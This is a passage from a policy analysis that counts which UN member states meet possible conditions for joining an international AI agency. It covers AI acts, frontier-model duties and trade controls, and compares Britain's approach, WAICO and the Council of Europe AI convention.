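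The 34 states known to have an AI act in force include none of Africa's 54 UN members and none of the 37 UN members that the UN classes as small island developing states, a group that includes Singapore. Six states belong to both groups, so together the groups make up 85 of the UN's 193 members, or 44%. IAPP monitors only four African countries (Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius and Nigeria) and no state in the Pacific islands or the Caribbean.

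An AI act would be an odd priority for most of these governments because they have no frontier developer to regulate and few officials to spare. They could meet the statute condition by copying a short AI promotion act from another country, but this would not improve safety.

Excluding these states altogether also carries a risk, because a compute haven needs only land, electricity and a willing government. The IAEA has a simplified safeguards arrangement, called a small quantities protocol, for states with little or no nuclear material. An AI agency could likewise let a state with no large data centre join if it promised to report any plan to build one, and require full legislation only once it had such a plan.

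### Whether general law could count as equivalent

A state without an AI act may argue that its other laws achieve the same thing. This is a serious argument, because some of those laws are stronger than several countries' AI acts. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. Neither Japan's nor El Salvador's AI act would let an official give such an order.

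An AI agency could judge such claims in the way the European Commission judges other countries' data protection laws. If the Commission recognises a country's law as "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, companies may send personal data there freely. The agency would need to check which law provides each power it expects a member to have.

| General law | What it can do about AI | What it misses |
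|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Stop unlawful use of personal data in training or automated decisions | Dangerous abilities that involve no personal data |
| Product safety | Make a manufacturer fix or recall an unsafe product that contains AI | Models that a company uses only internally and, in many countries, software sold on its own |
| Online content | Make platforms remove illegal material, including AI-generated material | What a model can do before anyone posts its output |
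| Cybersecurity | Make essential services protect their systems and report attacks | A developer's decision to train or release a dangerous model |

For harm to identifiable people, insisting on AI-specific law seems to put form above substance, and an agency could reasonably accept equivalent general laws for the duties and supervision conditions. It should not accept them for the frontier-model condition, because a company could obey every law in the table and still release a model it had never tested for its ability to assist a cyberattack.

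An agency should also be wary of accepting many laws in place of one clear responsibility. At least 13 British regulators have some role in AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The regulators told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that they needed more money and closer cooperation.

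That committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, rebuts the equivalence claim in detail. It found the law on AI "patchy and confused", with gaps that can leave injured people without a remedy. Large developers can also use contracts to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems. These businesses are often smaller and less able to spot a fault. The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions.

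### Britain's institute without a law

The AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, tests advanced models and researches their risks. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), says in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute has more than a hundred technical experts. The European Commission's evaluation unit began enforcement with far fewer. On technical skill alone, Britain would be among the strongest candidates for membership of an AI agency.

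Narayan's speech also contains the best argument for putting expertise before legislation. Parliament passed laws early in the Industrial Revolution to protect children in factories, but the laws achieved little until 1833, when Britain appointed inspectors to enforce them, initially four for thousands of mills. A country with an AI act but no competent officials is in a similar position to Britain before 1833.

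But the 1833 inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, whereas the institute's researchers need developers' consent. The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI, and listed ten gaps. Several correspond to powers an AI agency would expect a member to have.

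| What an agency would want a member to do | What the committee found in Britain |
|---|---|
| Examine a model before release | No statutory right of access |
| Verify a developer's safety claims | No independent verification |
| Control risky internal use of a model | Insufficient controls on training, containment and use before release |
| Learn about serious incidents | No mandatory incident reporting |
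| Delay or stop a release | No power to restrict or halt deployment |

Voluntary access has worked so far, but a developer can withdraw it when a test matters most. The committee pointed out that cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Companies can also limit what outsiders publish. At a 30 November hearing, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

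Britain has some rules aimed at AI. Narayan cites a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. The ban is useful, but it covers only one kind of abuse and does not regulate how companies develop or supervise their models, so Britain narrowly fails the duties condition. It more clearly fails the other four conditions that a state can currently meet.

The British government does not oppose legislation in principle. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but not to "look to law alone". On 20 November the government stressed the role of existing regulators in its reply to the human rights committee. Ten days later Burnham indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passes a dedicated AI law, and he set no timetable for one (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

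Burnham wants the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at its summit that November. It would rest on four principles, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
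- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

British law does not yet guarantee the second or third of these for frontier developers. Burnham argues for starting abroad because the problem crosses borders. The Commons committee likewise notes that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. This is only partly a reason to wait, because the EU faces the same companies and applies its AI Act to any model they put on its market.

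Burnham's sequence, in which Britain legislates only after an international agreement, also conflicts with an accession condition, because the agency would not admit Britain until Parliament had passed a law. The MIRI draft would avoid this by letting states join first and pass laws afterwards. So would provisional membership with a deadline, under which the institute could test models for the agency while Parliament worked on a bill.

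The government could use its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under tougher security rules and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would also allow further requirements to be added later, though Burnham accepts that it does not fully deal with AI. A short act that gave the institute a right to examine models, required developers to report incidents and let a minister delay a release would do more. With those three provisions Britain would meet the statute, duties and frontier-model conditions, and the supervision condition too if the act included penalties.

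British ministers could fairly object to being kept out while states with much weaker oversight get in. El Salvador and Russia meet the statute condition, but neither has shown that it can test a frontier model. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country's current approach to AI was fit for purpose. The objection is a good reason to reject the statute condition as a test of membership, but it doesn't justify exempting Britain from the stronger conditions, because the institute's expertise cannot protect anyone from a model that its developer refuses to hand over.

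## Existing AI agreements that admit states without an AI law

Burnham wants countries to agree on principles first and legislate afterwards. Two recent agreements already let states join without an AI law. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated, appears to require no AI law at any point. The Council of Europe's convention on AI obliges states to have suitable measures in place only once they have joined, and older laws can count as such measures.

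### What WAICO's members have signed

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended. However, WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports.

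The signatories do not appear to have published the agreement. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that it covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. CCTV also said that joining would not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. According to the trade publication Developing Telecoms, the agreement lets states take part whatever their values or system of government. An agreement presented in this way is very unlikely to require states to regulate AI before joining.

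The rule on entry into force is also unknown. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, which Xinhua published without the text of the agreement. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first state to ratify and invited more countries to join (Xinhua). WAICO probably does not yet exist in law, unless one or two ratifications are enough. It was still settling its leadership and governance after the signing, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European standardisation project in China.

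Its planned work is mostly practical. CCTV's report gives priority to training, joint research and wider access to AI for developing countries. *The Republic of Belarus became a co-founder* (2026), from Belarus's Ministry of Communications and Informatization, mentions a platform to match supply and demand for AI, and common approaches to technical standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonising standards among the main functions. None of these descriptions mentions inspections or penalties. As far as outsiders can tell, a state could join and have its officials trained without regulating its AI companies.

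WAICO could still influence regulation. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) treats it as part of a Chinese bid to set international rules, helped by models that developing countries can afford. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, ranked in the top three of one capability index in August 2026 and cost much less to run than the leading American models. If WAICO's members adopt common standards along with the technology, some could already have rules that differ from an AI agency's when they seek to join it.

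### Two founders out of 29

Requiring a national AI law would have excluded nearly all of WAICO's founders. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) breaks them down by region, which can be compared with the 34 UN members known to have an AI act in force.

| Founders on 16 July 2026 | Number | With an AI act known to be in force |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 0 |
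| Other Asian states | 12 | 1 (Kazakhstan) |
| African states | 10 | 0 |
| Russia, Belarus and Serbia | 3 | 1 (Russia) |
| Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 2 |

The only Asian UN members outside the EU known to have an AI act in force are Japan, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Vietnam. Vietnam signed two weeks after the ceremony. Japan and South Korea were not founders, since Chatham House describes all 29 founders as countries of the Global South, a term it uses broadly enough to include Russia.

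The condition would therefore have excluded 27 of the 29 founders, leaving only Kazakhstan and Russia. It would have excluded even China, the host, because its binding AI rules come from ministries.

Eight more states, Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Only Vietnam is known to have an AI act, so three of the 37 members are now known to have one. By mid-August a ninth state had joined, bringing the membership to 38, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. If that state also had an act, the total would be four.

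The other conditions that a state can already meet would be no easier for WAICO's members.

| Condition | Founders on 16 July known to pass | Later signatories known to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Kazakhstan, Russia | Vietnam |
| Duties | China, Kazakhstan | Vietnam |
| Supervision | China, Kazakhstan | None for certain; Vietnam is doubtful |
| Frontier-model | None | None |
| Permission | China | Vietnam |

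Ministries in other member states may have issued binding AI rules that attracted little attention abroad, so the true numbers of states meeting the duties and supervision conditions could be somewhat higher. A frontier regime is less likely to have gone unnoticed.

WAICO includes countries that a law requirement would exclude. Its members include 13 African states, among them Sudan, Tanzania and Togo, and at least two small island developing states, Cuba and Dominica. Most of these governments have clear reason to want training and cheaper access to AI.

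### How fifteen AI instruments choose their members

WAICO is not unusual in admitting states without an AI law. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a June 2026 paper by William Guey and four colleagues, compares fifteen international AI instruments and institutions by whom each one admits. For WAICO, it relies on China's public statements, because no agreement existed until the signing a month later.

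| Entry rule in the coding | Instruments and institutions |
|---|---|
| Open to any state | WAICO; China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative; UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics; the UN's dialogue and scientific panel on AI |
| Shared values | Council of Europe convention; Global Partnership on AI; G7 Hiroshima Process; network of AI safety institutes |
| Club | BRICS statement; Bletchley and Seoul summits |
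| Region | African Union strategy; ASEAN guide; EU AI Act |
| Capability | OECD principles |

None of the five entry rules concerns a state's own AI laws. The EU comes closest to having such a rule, because a country that joins must accept all EU law, including the AI Act. Serbia, a WAICO founder that has applied to join the EU, would have to do this if admitted. But the EU can demand this because membership brings much more than a role in AI policy. A new AI agency would have only chips or market access to offer states in return for meeting its law requirement.

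Guey and colleagues also scored each instrument's emphasis by adding its weights on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its weights on rights and safety. Each weight is at most one point, so scores can range from −2 to +3. WAICO scored +2, the Council of Europe convention −1.5 and the EU's AI Act −2. All four instruments that select members by shared values scored −1 or lower, while the four that admit any state scored between 0 and +2.

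That pattern suggests a trade-off between open membership and strict content, but the evidence is thin. The researchers chose fifteen prominent cases from more than a hundred AI governance institutions to represent the main political blocs. They also compared WAICO's founding statements with texts that other governments had spent years negotiating, a difference they acknowledge. Early declarations tend to be broad whatever the membership rule.

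The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits its member states, yet nearly every state belongs to it. An AI agency could in principle be as open and as strict if states accepted binding duties when they joined.

In June, before the signing, the researchers gave WAICO one point out of five for formal structure, based on whether it had a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. That score is now out of date, because WAICO has named members and, according to CCTV, rules for making decisions. It would not earn the point for a public charter while the agreement remains unpublished. Its classification as open to any state still fits the official descriptions.

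### Duties after joining the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024. The preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that share its values (Council of Europe, 2024).

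The EU, Britain, the United States, Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway and San Marino signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024. The EU's AI Act had been in force for five weeks, and none of the nine states had an AI act. If signing had required one, only the EU could have signed that day. More than two years later, Norway is the only one of the nine that may now have one.

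The convention's central duty is to "adopt or maintain" laws, administrative rules or other measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to a law firm's 2024 summary on LexBlog, the drafters chose this wording so that states could rely on measures they already had. A government with strong laws on privacy and discrimination could therefore argue that it needs to add little.

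Parties must apply seven principles, including transparency, accountability, equality and reliability. They also need procedures for these tasks:

- identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of AI systems, with testing before first use where appropriate
- giving people enough information to contest an AI decision that significantly affects their rights, and a way to complain
- telling people, where appropriate, that they are dealing with a machine
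- overseeing compliance through one or more bodies that the state names

These duties begin when the convention takes effect for a state that has ratified it, not when the state signs. A government may still change its law before ratifying so that it does not start out in breach. Switzerland's Federal Council, for example, has asked officials to draft legal amendments to prepare for ratification. The convention can thus lead to new legislation without making it a condition of entry.

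A state could nevertheless join the convention and comply with it without meeting any of the conditions that an AI agency might set. The convention applies fully to public authorities, but each party can choose whether to extend the same obligations to private companies or address their risks by other means. It generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, and it has no special duties for the most capable models. Ratification might therefore change nothing even for a company building the world's most capable model.

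Enforcement is weak as well. A state must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but according to the LexBlog summary, enforcement against a party is unlikely and compliance will depend mostly on public pressure. That pressure would probably have more effect on a government that cares about its human rights record than on one that joined for appearances.

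The convention takes effect at least three months after it has received five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025, and more than 50 countries have endorsed the convention if the EU's members are counted individually. Ratification has been much slower than signing. Even the EU, which signed on the first day, had only got as far as a formal proposal by June 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

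Any state can apply, but outsiders that did not help negotiate the text need unanimous approval. A country with an excellent AI law could therefore be rejected because one party objected to its politics. WAICO's official descriptions mention no comparable barrier. Georgia has signed both agreements, and neither required it to pass an AI act.

### What a law requirement would gain and lose

At least 34 UN members would qualify for an agency that admitted only states with an AI act, compared with WAICO's 38, so the agency would not necessarily be smaller. But only three or four states would be in both groups, and 27 of the 34 belong to the EU. The agency would be largely European, with hardly any of the developing countries that WAICO has attracted.

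Requiring a national AI law before entry gives members more influence over what that law contains, provided that the agency asks for more than the existence of a statute. If a state must have enforceable duties before it joins, the other members can examine its law and refuse entry until it fixes the gaps. They have much less influence once it has joined, because expelling a member is politically harder than keeping an applicant waiting. The convention's parties accept this weaker position to get governments such as Britain and Israel to commit early.

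A state that an agency turns away might also stop trying to qualify. It could join WAICO instead and get help with training and technology without changing its law. The Next Web reports that the United States was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese camp. If it carried this out, some governments would choose an organisation mainly by its political sponsor, and a well-designed requirement to have an AI law would have little effect on them.

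Provisional membership with a deadline for passing an AI law would follow the same order as the convention, but on stricter terms. It might suit Britain. WAICO's African members could join from the start, and would still have a reason to pass a law if the agency withheld its trade benefits until they did. The deadline is the weak point, because members could extend it for an important state that missed it.

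Admitting states without an AI law has also not been enough to bring the two leading AI powers into the same agreement. The United States signed the convention and China joined WAICO, but neither has done both. Both lack an AI act, so requiring one would exclude them, but dropping that requirement would remove only one of the obstacles to having them in the same agency.

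## How many states pass each condition, and who is left out

At least 34 of the UN's 193 member states have an AI act in force and so meet the statute condition. Twenty-eight meet the frontier-model condition, and none meet the trade condition. The EU's 27 members share one law and make up most of every total above zero. China passes three of the six conditions, and the United States passes none.

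### Results for all six conditions

The totals in the table include probable passes but not doubtful results. India and Uzbekistan appear because each probably meets the duties condition without an AI act.

| State | Statute | Duties | Supervision | Frontier-model | Permission | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU members (27) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| South Korea | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
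| Vietnam | Pass | Pass | Doubtful | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Kazakhstan | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Peru | Pass | Probable pass | Probable fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Japan | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Russia | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| El Salvador | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| China | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| India | Fail | Probable pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
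| Uzbekistan | Fail | Probable pass | Doubtful | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| United States | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Total out of 193** | **34** | **34** | **30** | **28** | **29** | **0** |
| **Share of UN members** | **17.6%** | **17.6%** | **15.5%** | **14.5%** | **15.0%** | **0%** |
| Taiwan (not in the total) | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The totals add up as follows:

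- Statute: 27 EU members + 7 others (South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Peru, Japan, Russia, El Salvador) = 34
- Duties: 27 + 4 clear passes (South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, China) + 3 probable ones (Peru, India, Uzbekistan) = 34
- Supervision: 27 + 3 (South Korea, Kazakhstan, China) = 30
- Frontier-model: 27 + 1 (South Korea) = 28
- Permission: 27 + 2 (Vietnam, China) = 29

Only the EU's members pass all five conditions that a state can currently meet. South Korea passes four of them.

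The first two totals are equal by coincidence. Japan, Russia and El Salvador have acts that do not yet place usable duties on companies, while China, India and Uzbekistan have such duties but no act. An agency that replaced the statute condition with the duties condition would change three of the eligible states but not the total.

Uzbekistan amended its general information law in January 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the amendment sets basic safeguards for AI and creates a penalty for unlawfully using AI to process or spread personal data. A ministerial order added binding rules in June, and a separate AI bill is still pending. It is doubtful that Uzbekistan passes the supervision condition, because the penalty covers only personal data.

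A few other states could raise the totals slightly. Norway would add one to the statute and duties columns, and perhaps to others, if its law implementing the EU's AI Act is now in force. Australia has a binding online safety standard that defines general-purpose AI or something close to it. The standard's duties apply to suppliers of internet services, not to model developers, but India's labelling rules also apply to online services, so Australia could fairly be counted as the 35th state in the duties column. A law Colombia passed in 2025 increases the penalties for identity fraud committed with AI. Like Britain's ban on AI-generated intimate images, it punishes one kind of misuse and does not regulate AI companies.

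The count of states that pass the frontier-model condition has the best outside support. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examined the laws of 20 jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, up to 30 July 2026. Of these, it found that only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide duties on providers to assess systemic risks. Only 22% of all the provisions it recorded were in binding law.

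The paper is less consistent about the narrower duty to test the model itself. According to its abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to do this, but its detailed results also count Article 30 of South Korea's act as such a requirement. If an agency required model testing and read Article 30 narrowly, South Korea would not qualify and the total would fall from 28 to 27.

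### Who could restrict trade

Six jurisdictions that matter to the chip supply chain already have laws they could use to control exports of AI chips, chip-making tools or materials.

| Jurisdiction | Main legal basis | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Controls on advanced AI chips and chip-making tools for China since October 2022 |
| Netherlands | EU rules on dual-use goods and a national regulation | Licences for advanced chip-making machines since September 2023 |
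| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment since July 2023 |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | Licences for goods on a list of strategic items |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | Restrictions on sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 |
| China | Export Control Law of 2020 | Licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, since August 2023 |

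According to Belfield, many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each nuclear good under international export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The other EU members also have a legal basis for controls, since EU law lets a government control additional goods for public security, but few of them make anything that an AI developer could not buy elsewhere.

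None of the six meets the trade condition, even setting aside that the agency does not exist. Their trade controls cover only exports and do not depend on the AI law in the buyer's country. Trager and colleagues also want a ban on imports from uncertified states, which none of the six has.

A state could model such a ban on aviation law. The American aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet ICAO's standards, and can ban airlines from countries that do not from flying to the United States. China's civil aviation law recognises foreign aircraft certificates and crew licences only if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. The EU has a similar rule. These governments have already accepted the principle of the trade condition in aviation, and could copy the wording once an AI agency has standards to refer to.

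The condition could differ between members. An export ban by Malta or El Salvador would change little, while a ban by the Netherlands or Taiwan could stop a country from getting advanced chips at all. For import rules, the size of a country's market matters more than what the country produces. An agency could ask the main chip suppliers for export controls, ask the large markets for import rules, and require only that other members not help anyone evade these measures.

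### How the wording changes the count

| Wording | Statute | Duties | Frontier-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As defined | 34 | 34 | 28 |
| Adopted laws count before they are in force | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Laws below the national level count | 35 | 36 | 29 |
| The EU counts as one member | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Every national act in the count is already at least partly in force, so counting laws once they are adopted, rather than once they take effect, would add only Russia, whose duties start in March 2027, to the duties column.

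If a treaty instead required every provision of the act to be in force, only 6 of the 34 states would pass, including El Salvador. The 27 EU states would fail until August 2028 because the EU postponed its high-risk rules, and Russia would also fail. A drafter could easily cause this by writing "fully in force" to sound rigorous.

An act that is fully in force may not yet apply to every company, as Vietnam's transition periods show. A treaty would therefore need to specify which date counts. The date when duties begin for new products would be most sensible, because an agency is mainly concerned with models that companies have yet to release.

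If a state could qualify with either an AI act or binding rules from a ministry, 37 states would pass: the 34 with acts, plus China, India and Uzbekistan. This wording would admit China without excluding Japan, but it would also admit states whose acts require almost nothing of companies.

Counting laws below the national level would add the United States to all three columns, because of California's laws, and the United Arab Emirates to the duties column, because of the rules in Dubai's financial centre. Such a law might cover only a small part of a country.

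If the EU counted as one member, eight members would have an AI act, and only two, the EU and South Korea, would meet the frontier-model condition. The 28 states that meet that condition are therefore covered by just two laws. If EU states were counted separately and the agency's treaty took effect after 20 qualifying states had ratified it, they could bring it into force on their own. If the agency then voted by simple majority, they could also set the standards for every member.

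### Published counts

Comparitech's count of 33 countries comes from a ranking of 178. The ranking is undated, but it lists Kazakhstan's AI act as in force and Vietnam's as not yet in force, so it describes the position between mid-January and the end of February 2026. Each country can get up to 14 points across 11 measures, including two points for an enacted law or one for a bill. Most of the other points are for what the law contains, such as protection against deepfakes, protection for children, a regulator or penalties.

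Comparitech's ranking has no measure for the most capable models. Kazakhstan scores 11 and South Korea 10, although only South Korea has duties for frontier developers. This makes the scores of little use to an AI agency, but the ranking's count of countries is close to 34. Five of the six countries outside the EU appear to be Kazakhstan, Vietnam, South Korea, El Salvador and China. Comparitech never clearly names the sixth.

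The sixth country may be Bahrain, since the ranking mentions prohibitions there as if they already applied. But the Inter-Parliamentary Union's tracker *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), last updated in May 2026, records that Bahrain's AI law had passed only one of two chambers. If the sixth country is Bahrain, removing it and China and adding Japan, Peru and Russia gives the present total (33 − 2 + 3 = 34). If it is Japan or Peru, removing China and adding Russia and the other of those two gives the same total (33 − 1 + 2 = 34).

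The sources disagree mainly about China. Comparitech records an AI act there, but the Inter-Parliamentary Union and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) do not. The Union's tracker lists AI activity in the parliaments of 68 countries, twice the number with an act, because it also counts inquiries and seminars.

The November 2026 study by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, assessed how prepared 24 governments were for the risks of frontier AI as of 31 August 2026. Thirteen of the countries are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and three are poorer. The study used 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, grouped into 22 indicators, and gave the country one of five tiers on each indicator, from S (the highest) to D. The top two tiers, S and A, stand for "relatively stable arrangements". The rules for two of the indicators matter most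 here.

| Tier | Laws, policies and ethical rules | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| S | Binding AI law across sectors, duties for general-purpose or generative models, rules on synthetic content, a national strategy, ethical principles and a decision against a specific AI product | An official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, arrangements to share information and a record of handling incidents; also either coverage of near misses or an official response to publicly recorded incidents |
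| A | At least one AI rule or bill, and at least one decision or investigation concerning a specific product | A reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a record of handling incidents |
| B | At least one AI rule or bill | A channel, a duty or a sharing arrangement; or both a record of handling incidents and an official response |
| C | A strategy and ethical principles | A record of handling incidents or an official response |
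| D | None of the above | None of the above |

More than half of the 24 countries reached tier S or A for law, but only six did for incident reporting and only five for controlling how companies deploy AI. This last indicator includes approval, licensing and filing requirements.

The result for law looks much better than the present count, in which only six of the same 24 countries have an AI act: France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. The difference comes from the tier rules, which count a ministry's rules as law and accept a state law or a bill before parliament for tier A if a regulator has also investigated an AI product. The United States would probably qualify with California's law and the Federal Trade Commission's 2025 demand for information from chatbot companies. So the study does not show that half the world has binding AI law. It also warns against applying its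 findings outside the sample, which is much richer than the world as a whole.

Its most useful rule for an AI agency is that adopting a law does not count as implementing it. To judge implementation, the researchers looked for records of action since January 2024, such as enforcement decisions or emergency exercises. Applying the same test here would change the results in the supervision column. China would pass easily, because its regulators have removed thousands of products. The EU's members would have to cite the Commission's requests for information, because the Commission has not yet fined a developer. South Korea would probably fail until its grace period ends. Kazakhstan would have to show that its ministry had used its powers.

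An agency should not apply this test on the first day, because a new regulator needs time to find a violation and companies may comply without being penalized. But having no inspections after two or three years would be good evidence that the law is not being enforced.

### Regions, incomes and populations

The next table counts Cyprus as European because it is in the EU. The last row uses UN population projections for 2026.

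| Region (number of UN members) | Statute | Duties | Supervision | Frontier-model | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (54) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asia (46) | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Europe (44) | 28 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (33) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oceania (14) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| United States and Canada (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **34** | **34** | **30** | **28** | **29** |
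| **Share of world population** | **11%** | **43%** | **23%** | **6%** | **24%** |

The statute and duties conditions each admit 34 states, but the states that meet the duties condition have almost four times as many people. Most of the difference comes from China and India. India only probably meets the duties condition, and without it the share of the world's population living in states that do would fall from 43% to 25%.

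The frontier-model condition leaves out 94% of the world's people, which would make it hard for the agency to claim that it represents humanity. That matters less if its job is to supervise a few companies, but its decisions would still affect the people left out.

All 34 states with an AI act are high-income or upper-middle-income countries. Two poorer countries, India and Uzbekistan, meet the duties condition. Income only partly explains which states have an act, because Britain, Canada, Australia and Switzerland are rich and have none. The World Internet Conference also found that richer countries were generally better prepared, but that countries with similar overall results had quite different strengths.

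According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile would require providers to assess systemic risks. None had become law when the research finished in July. If all four passed with those duties intact, the number of states meeting the frontier-model condition would rise from 28 to 32 and include African and Latin American states for the first time.

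### Developers and computing power

The states that build the most capable models are the most clearly missing. Under the same paper's definition, a country hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada come closest outside the United States and China, but both are estimated to fall below that threshold. So no EU member would bring a frontier developer into the agency, and neither would South Korea.

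Computing power is just as concentrated. In March 2025, about 75% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers that Epoch AI tracks was in the United States and about 15% was in China, leaving about 10% for all other countries, including those without an AI act. The data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, and companies have built many large data centres since then. The shares in 2026 may be different, but they would have to change enormously for the 34 states with acts to hold a majority.

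| Condition | Largest share of AI computing power that the passing states could have held in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Statute | 10% |
| Duties | 25%, including China |
| Supervision | 25%, including China |
| Frontier-model | 10% |
| Permission | 25%, including China |

These shares understate what the members could control, because the laws of the EU and South Korea also cover foreign models sold in their markets. But neither the EU nor South Korea can inspect a data centre in Texas, and an agency that wants to check training runs needs the countries that host the chips as members.

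### Whether the requirement excludes the wrong states

A requirement that admits El Salvador but excludes both the United States and China seems poorly targeted. This is a valid objection to the statute condition, and it also holds for Britain.

This argument is less convincing against the frontier-model condition. That condition also excludes the United States and China, but because neither has national duties aimed at the companies that most need them. Removing it would admit both countries without creating those duties. Governments that regulate their developers would then share chips and markets with competitors that face fewer obligations.

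The agency could also begin without them. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states might start the system and admit others later. They argue that an early agreement may require a small group, and that having this option could make a broad agreement easier to reach. Enforcement would be difficult without the United States because the members could not withhold American-designed chips, although the Netherlands and South Korea would still control important parts of the supply chain. A founding group that met the frontier-model condition could set standards and restrict its own market, but it would struggle to pressure the two largest AI powers.

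How unfair exclusion is depends partly on how much it harms the excluded country. Under Belfield's plan, the limits would apply only to large quantities of the most advanced AI chips, which make up less than 1% of high-end chips. An excluded country could still buy ordinary computers and use models that run elsewhere for its hospitals and schools. Trager and colleagues' import ban would do more harm, because it could affect any exporter whose products contain AI from an uncertified country.

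### Ways to admit states that fail

Provisional membership with a deadline for passing the necessary law could suit Brazil and Britain, and also the United States if Congress were willing to act. But in February 2026 the head of the American delegation at a summit in New Delhi said that the country "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to Dawn, and more time to pass a law would not remove that objection.

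States also miss deadlines. Most EU members were late in appointing their AI authorities, even though the Commission can take them to court. An AI agency would have weaker powers than the Commission, but it could make a provisional member's benefits end automatically on the deadline unless the other members voted to extend them. Trager and colleagues' plan for trade bans also makes enforcement the default.

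Recognising equivalent law would help a different group of states. China, India and Uzbekistan have binding rules that an agency could accept in place of an act. The aviation rules provide a workable test, which is whether another country's requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum.

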